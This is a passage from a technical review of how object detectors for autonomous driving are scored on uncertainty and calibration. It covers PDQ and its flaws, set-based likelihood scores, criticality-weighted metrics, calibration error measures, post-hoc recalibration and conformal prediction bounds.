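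The score is highest when the reported error is about equal to the true error. Hall and colleagues confirmed this on 5,000 COCO images, using simulated detectors whose true error they controlled. At every level of true error, the detector that reported that same level scored best.

The plain box scores so badly because Hall and colleagues gave every pixel outside it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴, since zero would have made the loss infinite. The score depends heavily on this constant. *Cumulative Consensus Score*, a 2025 paper on judging detectors without labels, adapts the pairwise form of PDQ to ordinary detectors and sets the constant at 0.1. With that value, the plain box would have a spatial quality of about 0.57 if the background loss covered only pixels inside the drawn box.

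Label quality *Q*_L is the probability that the detector gives to the object's true class, even if another class has a higher probability. The overall quality of a detection is the geometric mean of its spatial quality and label quality, √(*Q*_S · *Q*_L), so it is zero if either is zero. A detection with a spatial quality of 0.4 and a label quality of 0.9 has an overall quality of √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6.

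An image usually contains several objects and several detections. The evaluation software computes the quality of every possible pair, then uses a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. A matched pair with a quality above zero is a hit. The remaining detections are false alarms and the remaining objects are misses. The final score divides the total quality *q* of the hits by the number of all three:

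$$PDQ=\frac{\sum_i q_i}{N_{\text{hits}}+N_{\text{false alarms}}+N_{\text{misses}}}$$

If the detection with a quality of 0.6 is the only hit, and there is one false alarm and one miss, PDQ is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

The formula fixes how misses are weighed against false alarms. If the detector in this example found the object it missed with a quality of 0.6, PDQ would double to 1.2/3 = 0.4. Three more false alarms would bring it back to 1.2/6 = 0.2. The formula therefore treats three false alarms here as being as bad as one missed object, and nothing about driving suggests that ratio.

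### Ordinary and probabilistic detectors under PDQ

Hall and colleagues tested real detectors on the same 5,000 images. They also made a probabilistic version of the most accurate detector, a Faster R-CNN, by measuring the spread of the overlapping boxes that NMS would delete. The last column of the table gives the share of the 36,781 objects that each detector missed under PDQ's scoring.

| | Score threshold | mAP | PDQ | Spatial quality | Label quality | Missed |
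|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 37.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 88.2% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.05 | 39.0% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Faster R-CNN with box uncertainty | 0.5 | 35.5% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 90.7% | 36% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 29.7% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 53% |
| SSD with dropout | 0.5 | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 71% |

Adding box uncertainty to Faster R-CNN more than doubled its PDQ, while its mAP fell by about two points. False alarms also roughly halved, from 20,444 to 10,016. With the old number of false alarms, PDQ would still have been about 23%, so most of the gain came from better hits.

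Lowering the confidence threshold of the ordinary Faster R-CNN to 0.05 raised its mAP but cut its PDQ by almost two thirds, because the extra false alarms far outnumbered the roughly 5,400 extra objects it found. Hall and colleagues consider this an advantage of PDQ, since a robot has to deal with every box its detector reports.

With dropout, SSD, an older and less accurate detector, scored slightly higher on PDQ than the ordinary Faster R-CNN, even though it missed 71% of the objects, compared with 33% for Faster R-CNN. An engineer choosing a detector for a vehicle would be unwise to follow that ranking. Hall and colleagues say that PDQ should complement mAP, not replace it.

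### How contestants raised their scores

*The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition that Hall's group judged using PDQ. Contestants had to detect objects in 18 simulated videos, filmed by day and by night from three camera heights. An early leader was a Faster R-CNN with a PDQ of 14.1%. It assigned the same error to every box, so its output didn't show which boxes were less accurate.

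*A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (Ammirato and Berg, 2019) explains how its detector came second. Extra training raised the detector's mAP on a validation scene from 12.1% to 14.1% but lowered its PDQ from 7.2% to 5.7%, mainly because the detector produced more false alarms. Ammirato and Berg then adjusted its output without further training.

| Adjustment | PDQ before | PDQ after |
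|---|---|---|
| Delete boxes with a score below 0.5 | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Give every corner coordinate a variance of 7.5 | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| Make the variance proportional to the size of the box instead | 15.8% | 16.4% |
| Shrink every box by 10% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

Ammirato and Berg tested each of the first two adjustments with the other already in place, so their gains can't be added together. Deleting the low-scoring boxes reduced false alarms from 41,771 to 2,875 but also removed over a third of the hits. Shrinking the boxes helped because a smaller box puts less probability on the background, while the large variance still covers the edges of the object.

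Ammirato and Berg also set every remaining class score to 1.0, which gave the highest PDQ. Label quality counts only for hits, so a false alarm with a score of 1.0 lowers PDQ no more than one with a score of 0.5. They write that this seems "not in the spirit of PDQ". After more training, their final score on the test videos was 21.4%.

### Is PDQ a proper scoring rule?

Harakeh and Waslander argue that it is not, which would let a detector raise its score by misstating its uncertainty. They compared three predictions for one object, all with the same stated variance.

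| Predicted box | NLL (lower is better) | Energy score (lower is better) | Spatial quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels too small on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 51.9% |
| 15 pixels too large on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 46.0% |
| 14 pixels too large on every side | 19.33 | 21.21 | 50.0% |

The box that is 15 pixels too small gets a higher spatial quality than the more accurate box that is 14 pixels too large. This fits Ammirato and Berg's experience with shrinking boxes, but it doesn't quite prove the point, because two proper rules can also rank a pair of imperfect predictions differently, as NLL and the energy score sometimes do.

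A more direct proof uses the class label. Suppose an object is a truck with probability 0.7 and a car with probability 0.3, and the box stays the same. The score is then proportional to the square root of the probability the detector assigns to the true class. Reporting the true probabilities gives an expected value of 0.7 × √0.7 + 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.750. Reporting 0.85 and 0.15 instead gives 0.762, so the detector scores higher on average by overstating its confidence.

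PDQ is also limited in practice because it assumes that box corners follow Gaussian distributions in a two-dimensional image. Feng and colleagues see no straightforward way to extend it to the three-dimensional boxes that many vehicles use, and other distributions may fit better than the Gaussian. In *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022) got considerably lower NLL from three detectors when they replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

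PDQ depends on which boxes are submitted, although Hall and colleagues describe it as free of thresholds. Hess and colleagues measured a PDQ of 26.2% for a DETR with a well-chosen score threshold and 3.3% for the same DETR without one, because without a threshold every low-scoring box that matches no object counts as a full false alarm.

### Hits, misplaced boxes and false alarms

Harakeh and Waslander suggest grouping detections by type of error and scoring each group separately. They first delete low-scoring boxes, using the threshold that gives the best balance of precision and recall. They then sort the rest by their highest IoU with any labelled object:

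- A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a hit, unless a higher-scoring box has already hit the same object, in which case it is a duplicate.
- A box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is misplaced.
- A box with an IoU of 0.1 or less is a false alarm.

For the DETR they trained with the energy score, this gave about 24,900 hits, 10,236 misplaced boxes and 9,761 false alarms on COCO.

Each group gets both a local and a non-local score where possible. For boxes, these are NLL and the energy score. For classes, they are NLL and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for all others). False alarms have no true box, so Harakeh and Waslander treat "background" as the correct class and, for the boxes, report only how spread out the predicted distributions are.

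The two class scores can rank detections differently. Suppose a detector draws a box around empty road and gives "background" a probability of 0.4 and "truck" 0.6. Its NLL is 0.92 and its Brier score 0.72. Another detector gives "background" 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over 13 classes. Its NLL is worse, at 1.05, but its Brier score is better, at 0.46, because no wrong class has a high probability. Harakeh and Waslander found a similar pattern in DETR, whose false alarms had a better NLL but a worse Brier score than its misplaced boxes.

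For boxes, the energy score identifies detectors that predict a large error everywhere, but it hardly distinguishes between detectors that all predict very small errors. NLL does distinguish between these, so Harakeh and Waslander recommend using both.

Harakeh and Waslander's method makes it easier to see where a detector's estimates go wrong, but it produces a table of results with no rule for choosing the best detector. It also has no group for missed objects, because they thought a probabilistic analysis would add nothing to earlier work on them. This is a serious omission for driving. The IoU limits also don't account for stated uncertainty, so a badly placed box is put in the same group whether its stated uncertainty is high or low.

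### Scoring the whole set of objects

Hess and colleagues avoid sorting detections by IoU. They treat the complete set of objects in an image as one random quantity and calculate the NLL of the true set. Each detection *i* has a probability *r*ᵢ that its object exists, as well as distributions over its class *c* and its box *b*. For one way of pairing detections with objects, the score is

$$-\sum_{\text{hits}}\log\big(r_i\,p_i(c)\,p_i(b)\big)\;-\sum_{\text{false alarms}}\log(1-r_i)\;+\;\text{cost of missed objects}$$

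The full score combines the 25 most likely pairings. A false alarm with *r* = 0.9 now adds 2.30, and one with *r* = 0.1 adds 0.11. To calculate the penalty for missed objects, Hess and colleagues merge all predictions with *r* below 0.1 into one diffuse distribution, which describes where the detector may have overlooked something. A missed object adds less to the score if it lies where this distribution is high.

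This is a proper scoring rule for the whole task, and it needs no score threshold. Hess and colleagues also used a slightly simplified version as a training loss. The table shows some of their results on COCO. The last column, derived from their averages, gives the number of objects per image that the score counts as missed, out of about 7.4.

| Detector and training loss | mAP | PDQ with threshold | Set NLL (lower is better) | Missed per image |
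|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, energy score | 40.7% | 26.2% | 120.3 | 0.7 |
| DETR, set NLL | 38.9% | 27.1% | 124.2 | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet, energy score | 36.2% | 22.8% | 127.7 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet, set NLL | 36.1% | 25.1% | 121.0 | 1.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, set NLL | 32.6% | 19.9% | 117.8 | 2.3 |

The Faster R-CNN has the best set NLL in the table, but it also has the lowest mAP, and almost a third of the objects are covered only by its diffuse distribution. The RetinaNet trained with the energy score misses the fewest objects but has the worst set NLL. Hess and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice when finding as many objects as possible matters most. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average, so the safer of two imperfect detectors can still get the worse score.

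### Minimum uncertainty error

A planner might only need a way to identify unreliable boxes. Miller and colleagues introduced uncertainty error, which measures how well a threshold on stated uncertainty does this. It averages the share of correct detections above the threshold and the share of false ones below it. If a threshold flags 10% of the correct detections and lets 30% of the false ones through, the uncertainty error is 20%. The minimum uncertainty error is the value at the best possible threshold.

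The minimum uncertainty error depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it is useful for testing warnings but not for testing how much distance a planner should leave. If we multiply every stated standard deviation by ten, the best threshold also rises tenfold and the score stays the same. A detector whose stated errors are all ten times too small can therefore have a perfect score, even though a car that leaves room only for the stated error would drive much too close to other cars.

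### How dangerous is a particular mistake?

None of these scores accounts for how dangerous a mistake is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead.

They instead measure a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand while the detector fails to see it. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a vehicle travelling at speed *v* with a reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

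$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-vt)}$$

Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that detects a mattress 50 metres ahead has to brake at 2.1 m/s². If it detects the mattress only at 15 metres, it has to brake at 8.9 m/s², close to their limit of 10 m/s² for emergency braking.

The score for a false alarm is the average braking demand multiplied by the time the false object persists, which gives the speed the vehicle would needlessly lose. In one recording, a tracker reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand was moderate throughout, but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

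On two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds. Their collision check also lacks lane information, so it can include objects that would never get in the vehicle's way. The researchers propose the method for finding important failures in recorded data, and say it can't replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

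Other researchers weight the objects or leave some of them out:

- Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine an object's speed, orientation, distance and size with the damage a collision could cause.
- *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error about the lane can change which objects are dangerous.
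- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calculates average precision only for unobstructed objects that matter to planning, and compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres because corners determine how much room the vehicle has.

### Does a better detection lead to a better decision?

A more direct test runs the planning software twice, once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, and compares the results. PKL, a measure from 2020, does this with a planner trained on recorded driving. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) uses a similar idea to test whether better perception improves driving decisions. It runs the same detector on each image at low and high resolution, passes both sets of objects to a driving controller, and scores the resulting commands against the true scene.

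In one image, the detector missed a bus at low resolution and found it at high resolution. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the system misjudged its position from the single camera image and placed it in the path. The controller braked hard unnecessarily, so finding the bus led to a worse decision than missing it.

Such cases were common. Across several datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the switches to high resolution that affected the decision score made it worse. On nuScenes, detection quality and decision quality moved in opposite directions in 25% to 51% of the images where both changed. In most images, however, the switch had no effect on the decision score. With one braking controller, the score changed in only 273 of 3,376 images.

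These results are a strong reason not to treat a detection score as a measure of safety. However, they come from single decisions, and some of the controllers were very simple. Cong and Luong leave open how the effects would add up over a whole drive, where a vehicle can correct a bad decision a moment later. They also compared image resolutions, not uncertainty estimates.

A drawback of scores based on planning is that they depend on the planner. Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception could help one planner and harm another, so a ranking of detectors may not carry over from one company's vehicles to another's. In *Probabilistic Object Detection: Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities* (2020), Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that engineers should fit uncertainty estimates to the task that uses them. For example, an error measured in pixels is of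 little direct use to software that plans in metres.

For such a test to measure the value of the uncertainty estimates, the planner also has to use them. Cong and Luong's braking controller receives a list of objects and places each one at a single position on the road. It would issue the same command whether the detector's stated error was 2.5 pixels or 40, so a score based on that command, like mAP, would not depend on the stated error.

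## When a detector says 80%, is it right 80% of the time?

A planner that acts on a detector's probabilities needs them to be calibrated. If it slows down for any detection with a probability above 0.3, it will slow too rarely when detections given 0.3 are correct 60% of the time, and too often when they are correct only 5% of the time.

The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the detections into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct detections, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

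$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{n}\frac{|I_n|}{|D|}\,\big|\text{precision}(n)-\text{confidence}(n)\big|$$

Here |*I*ₙ| is the number of detections in bin *n* and |*D*| is the total number.

Suppose a detector gives 200 detections a score of 0.9, of which 140 are right, and 800 a score of 0.6, of which 560 are right. Precision is 70% in both bins, so the gaps between score and precision are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Without bins, these errors would mostly cancel, leaving a gap of 0.04 between the average score of 0.66 and the overall precision of 0.70.

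Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction can't be calibrated unless its score is 0 or 1. A detection with a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Calibration is a property of groups of detections, and estimates from small groups are noisy. In a bin of ten detections with a true precision of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.11 between the observed and true precision. With 1,000 detections, the average gap is about 0.01.

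### What counts as a correct detection

Whether a detection counts as right depends on the IoU threshold. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a calibration error for a Faster R-CNN of 19.2% at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75.

The threshold can change which detector looks better. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) compared RetinaNet with FCOS, another one-stage detector, on everyday photographs. RetinaNet's error was about half of FCOS's at a threshold of 0.5 (8.0% against 15.8%) but larger at 0.75 (17.9% against 15.6%).

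A fixed IoU threshold is strictest for small objects. If a box has the right size but lies *d* pixels too far to one side, its IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is its width. An error of two pixels gives an IoU of 0.88 for a box 32 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 4 pixels wide. The detection of a distant pedestrian can therefore count as false even when the box is only two pixels off. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) proposes a measure based on the error in pixels, which doesn't penalize small boxes more heavily. This measure may not suit a vehicle either, because two pixels correspond to more centimetres on a distant person than on a near one.

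Calibration error does not count missed objects, because they have no score. If a test set contains 100 cars and the detector returns ten boxes with a score of 0.9, nine of them right, its calibration error is zero although it missed 91 cars. An engineer who picks the score threshold with the lowest calibration error may get a detector like this. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that ordinary calibration errors are lowest when the detector keeps only a tiny set of very confident predictions. The paper's alternative measure, which averages over the labelled objects, was best at a threshold of about 0.3.

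The result also depends on where in the detection process you measure it. Huseljic and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's class probabilities were too low before post-processing steps such as NMS and too high afterwards.

### Measures made for detectors

A detector can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about small objects or objects near the edge of the image. Küppers and colleagues found that calibration errors grew towards the image boundaries, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement may first appear. They proposed the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which sorts detections into bins by position, width and height as well as by score.

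Dividing each of the five quantities into five intervals gives 3,125 bins. Many are nearly empty, and Küppers and colleagues ignored any with fewer than eight detections. Results with different numbers of bins aren't comparable. Confusingly, most later papers use the name D-ECE for the simple version that bins detections by score alone. The D-ECE figures below are also for that version unless they mention box size.

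D-ECE doesn't measure how well a correct box fits the object. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduced the localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the average score in each bin with the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If detections with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time and the correct ones have an average IoU of 0.75, the D-ECE is zero but the LaECE is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. LaECE also averages over classes so that common classes don't dominate the result.

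Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) dropped the IoU threshold in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. Under their measure, LaECE₀, a box that overlaps a car with an IoU of 0.48 should ideally have a score of 0.48, whereas its ideal score would be zero under D-ECE with a threshold of 0.5. This keeps information about imperfect boxes, but a score of 0.6 could then mean either that a car is certainly there but its box is imprecise, or that there is a 60% chance of a car with a perfect box. A planner would need to treat those cases differently, which is a reason to report box uncertainty separately.

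Popordanoska and colleagues replaced the bins with a density-based estimate. For each detection, they estimate the typical correctness at that score from all the other detections, giving more weight to those with similar scores:

$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}k_{ij}\,z_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}k_{ij}},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\hat z_i-s_i\big|$$

Here *N* is the number of detections, *s*ᵢ is the score of detection *i*, *ẑ*ᵢ is the typical correctness at that score, and *k*ᵢⱼ is the weight given to detection *j*. The correctness *z*ⱼ can be binary (0 or 1) or the IoU itself. In a simulation where the true error was known, this measure was about as accurate as D-ECE with a few thousand detections. Its main advantage is that it has no jumps at bin edges, so a network can minimize it during training.

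### Calibration plots for box coordinates

Box uncertainty can be tested in a similar way. If a detector reports a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels for each edge, about 68% of the true edges should lie within 10 pixels of the prediction and 95% within 20. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, only 38% will lie within 10 pixels and 68% within 20. A calibration plot shows the stated probability on one axis and the observed frequency on the other, so a calibrated detector's curve follows the diagonal.

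Feng and colleagues drew such plots for each box output of their 2019 lidar detector. For most outputs, the detector was underconfident at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones. The overconfidence is more dangerous for a vehicle, because a range that should almost always contain a car's position misses it too often.

These plots treat each coordinate separately. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between errors in a car's length and errors in its position along the road, for cars roughly straight ahead that faced towards or away from the vehicle. A detector could pass the test for each coordinate and still misjudge how often both are wrong at once.

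### Repairs after training

Engineers can correct the scores of a finished detector by fitting a function that maps each score to a better one. They need labelled images that the detector did not train on, because its performance on the training images is misleadingly good. Two common methods first convert the score *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then apply

$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

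where *σ* converts log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling fits only *a*, which it writes as 1/*T*, and sets *b* to zero. Platt scaling fits both.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves the other scores either all towards 0.5 or all away from it, so it can't correct both groups in the example with 1,000 detections. A temperature of 0.48 raises 0.6 to the correct 0.7, but also raises 0.9 to 0.99. The ECE still falls from 0.12 to 0.06, even though the most confident detections are now more overconfident.

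Platt scaling can set *a* to zero and give every detection a score of 0.7. This reduces the error to zero, but the scores no longer distinguish between detections. That loses no useful information in this example, since both groups were right equally often.

Isotonic regression, the third common method, fits a step function that never goes down as the score rises. It can follow almost any pattern, so it can correct overconfidence at one end of the score range and underconfidence at the other, but it needs more data.

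All three use only the score. Küppers and colleagues extended Platt scaling and similar methods to also use the box's position and size. With SSD, a score-only correction reduced the ordinary calibration error to 1.3%, but the error measured across box sizes fell only from 11.4% to 10.7%. Using width and height brought the error across box sizes down to 4.7%. Position helped much less. For Faster R-CNN, the error measured across image positions was 5.1% with the best score-only correction and 4.6% with the best one that used position. Some of the remaining error may be noise from small bins.

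Temperature scaling adjusts box variances by dividing each one by a constant. Feng and colleagues tested temperature scaling and isotonic regression on their lidar detector. The calibration error, averaged over the class score and six box outputs, fell from 0.159 to 0.059 with temperature scaling and to 0.011 with isotonic regression. Neither method moves the boxes, so accuracy doesn't change.

Isotonic regression's output is no longer a Gaussian, which is a practical drawback because the Kalman filters that many vehicles use to track objects are designed for Gaussian inputs. Temperature scaling keeps the Gaussian. It also worked with just 0.4% of the data set aside for fitting, while isotonic regression got much worse with that little data. Neither method guarantees how often a range will contain the true edge on new data.

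### Repairs compared with special training

Developers can instead add a calibration term to the training loss, much as they can train with the energy score to make box uncertainty more accurate. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) adds a term that rewards high scores for correct detections and low scores for wrong ones. *Cal-DETR* (2023) also uses variation between a transformer's layers as a sign of uncertainty. Both papers reported lower calibration errors than existing methods, including on data unlike the training set.

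Kuzucu and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were unfair to the simple corrections. They used Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR, and randomly split the COCO validation images in half, fitting the corrections on one half and testing on the other.

| | D-ECE | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 9.8% | 43.6% |
| *Cal-DETR* | 8.7% | 44.4% |
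| Isotonic regression, fitted on another dataset | 14.2% | 44.1% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on COCO | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on COCO | 0.9% | 44.1% |

The fourth row explains much of the disagreement. Earlier papers had fitted the repairs on one dataset and tested them on another, which made isotonic regression worse than no correction. They also used a fixed score threshold of 0.3. When Kuzucu and colleagues varied the threshold, *Cal-DETR* beat temperature scaling only at 0.3, even with the temperature fitted on the wrong dataset.

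A third problem was poor training. On Cityscapes, earlier work had trained detectors for only 50 passes through about 3,000 images, after which *Cal-DETR* had a lower D-ECE than the ordinary detector (8.4% against 13.8%). With four times as many passes and larger images, the ordinary detector reached 2.9% and *Cal-DETR* 4.0%. The ordinary detector's mAP also rose from 26.8% to 36.1%.

The repairs have an advantage in this comparison, because engineers fit them to labelled data from the test distribution and to the same measure used in the test. Platt scaling fitted for one measure, D-ECE, made another, LaECE, worse, raising it from 13.2% to 16.3%. But Kuzucu and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted the repairs for LaECE instead, and isotonic regression improved LaECE₀ for all 14 detectors. The errors ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before correction and from 6.7% to 8.9% after it.

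Individual scores improved much less than averages. For Deformable DETR on COCO, the average gap between a detection's score and its IoU fell only from 27.1 to 23.1 percentage points.

Popordanoska and colleagues' density-based loss had given less clear results a year earlier. On Cityscapes, it reduced RetinaNet's calibration error from 23.3% to 17.3%, but temperature scaling reduced it to 18.7%, and the 1.4-point gap between the two methods is well within the variation between runs. Training with the loss also lowered mAP by two points.

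More recent work mostly supports the simple repairs. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the methods on their two 3D detectors in 2026. Without correction, the D-ECE was 8.6% with cameras and 15.5% with lidar. With *Cal-DETR* it was 9.3% and 15.5%, while isotonic regression fitted separately for each class reduced it to 3.0% and 1.9%. This is a hard test for *Cal-DETR*, which was designed for two-dimensional boxes.

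Zhang and Su argue for calibrating during training because a wrong definition of "correct" distorts what the network learns before any later correction can be applied. They tested this on infrared drone images of people who were often only a few pixels wide. Adding a calibration term based on IoU raised the calibration error from 6.9% to 7.6% in the images where people stood out least from the background. Their pixel-based term did better, and adding isotonic regression improved calibration further.

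This shows that a badly chosen calibration term does harm, but it is weak evidence that calibrating a detector during training works better than correcting its scores afterwards. Zhang and Su also measured the average gap between each score and whether the box was correct by their own pixel-based criterion. The gap was 0.105 with no calibration term, 0.109 with the pixel-based term and 0.104 with isotonic regression applied to the IoU-trained detector. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

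### When conditions change

A calibration correction fitted on clear-weather images may not work in fog. Kuzucu and colleagues measured LaECE₀ for Deformable DETR on ordinary and shifted images, but fitted isotonic regression only on the ordinary ones. Obj45K, in the last row, consists of everyday photographs from a different dataset.

| Test images | No correction | *Cal-DETR* | Isotonic regression |
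|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 20.3% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Cityscapes, artificial fog | 18.5% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Cityscapes, other corruptions | 21.4% | 23.0% | 16.4% |
| COCO | 12.7% | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Obj45K | 16.4% | 18.8% | 17.2% |

The correction still worked well in fog and kept some of its benefit under the other corruptions, but on Obj45K it was slightly worse than no correction. *Cal-DETR* did even worse on that dataset, so calibration during training did not provide the robustness that might have justified it.

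Beemelmanns and colleagues' correction, class-by-class isotonic regression, also worked less well on corrupted data. The error after correction rose from 3.0% to 7.4% with cameras and from 1.9% to 7.1% with lidar, still far below the uncorrected 13.0% and 22.5%.

To reduce the problem, they made the correction depend on feature density, so objects with unusual features can get a different correction from familiar ones with the same score. On corrupted data, this barely helped class-by-class isotonic regression, whose error fell to 7.2% and 6.9%. It helped more when they fitted the correction in Boston and tested the camera detector in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

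Fitting the correction on a small amount of data from the new conditions can reduce the error further. Feng and colleagues applied corrections fitted on KITTI to nuScenes, which has different cities, weather and sensors. The average error fell from 0.218 to 0.126 with temperature scaling and 0.120 with isotonic regression. When they fitted the corrections on 1% of the nuScenes data, it fell to 0.078 and 0.030, respectively. But somebody has to label that data, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that recalibration without labels from the new conditions is difficult. A company can label foggy images before winter, but it can't label images of a sudden dust storm in time to help a vehicle already driving through it.

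### Rare classes and good averages

The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all detections, so it can be low even when a detector is badly calibrated on rare objects. If a class makes up one detection in 10,000, switching those detections from all right to all wrong changes the ECE by at most 0.0001. A detector could give every one of them a score of 0.9, be wrong each time, and still have a low ECE.

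Averaging the error over classes makes such a failure visible. With seven classes, a class that is always wrong at a score of 0.9 adds 0.13 to the average. The average also shows when a correction works only for common objects. When Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted one isotonic regression for all classes together, the class-averaged D-ECE on ordinary data was 7.5% with cameras and 9.9% with lidar. Correcting each class separately gave 3.0% and 1.9%.

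Correcting each class separately requires enough examples of each, though. A class that makes up one in 10,000 detections appears ten times among 100,000, too few to tell a gap of 0.1 from chance. On LVIS, a dataset with about a thousand classes, many of them rare, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce one detector's LaECE₀ from 25.2% to 17.1%. The remaining error is about twice the corrected error on COCO or Cityscapes.

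Some methods adjust the scores of rare classes to make the detector more accurate on them, rather than to improve calibration. The adjustment in *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024) also lowered LaECE₀ on LVIS, but only by 1.9 percentage points.

A detector with no class for mattresses has no class average to use for one, and if it misses the mattress, there is no score to correct. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* tried to get around this by using detection scores to estimate whether a region was empty. Platt scaling almost eliminated the calibration error for regions of one size, but for other sizes the error was about as large as it was without correction.

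If the detector reports the mattress, it gives it the wrong label. Suppose it labels 1,000 boxes "truck" with a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are trucks. The truck class is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if one of the 100 errors is a mattress and the detector makes the same mistake with every mattress. A correction that uses only the class and score can't lower the mattress's score without also lowering the scores of the 900 trucks.

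## Can the error of a box be given a guaranteed bound?

Recalibration usually improves a detector's stated ranges, but it does not guarantee how often they will contain the true edge of a new object. Conformal prediction gives that guarantee for any finished detector, without assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

For one edge of a box, the most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

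1. Set aside labelled objects that the detector did not train on, say 999 of them.
2. Run the detector on them and record how many pixels off it places the left edge of each.
3. Sort these errors and take a high one, such as the 900th smallest.
4. Add a margin of that size on both sides of the left edge of every new box.

If the 900th smallest error is 12 pixels and the detector places a new car's left edge at pixel column 100, the range runs from 88 to 112. Such ranges contain the true edge at least 90% of the time.

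### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the held-out objects and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order. Random draws from the same roads and conditions meet this requirement.

Now add the new car's unknown error to the 999 recorded ones. If no two errors are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is therefore among the 900 smallest with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases it is no larger than the 900th smallest of the other 999. In general, with *n* held-out objects and a tolerated failure rate *α*, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where

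$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

This argument holds for any detector, but a poor one gets wide margins, as an apparent bug in one experiment illustrates. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) aimed to leave at most 5% of each object's area uncovered on average. With YOLOv8 they left 4.9% uncovered, but the margins stretched the boxes to nearly four times their original width and height. When Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) repeated the experiment in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, they had to stretch the boxes by only 30% to leave 5.3% uncovered. They think the original software had probably rescaled the boxes wrongly and put them far from the objects, so the margins grew to compensate.

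The 90% is also an average over all the sets of held-out objects engineers might have drawn. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, note that with 1,000 held-out objects the actual coverage may lie between about 88% and 92%. With 10,000, it should be within half a percentage point of 90%.

### From one edge to a whole box

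*Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to boxes around pedestrians. A box has four coordinates, and if the range for each fails 10% of the time, at least one range could fail up to 40% of the time.

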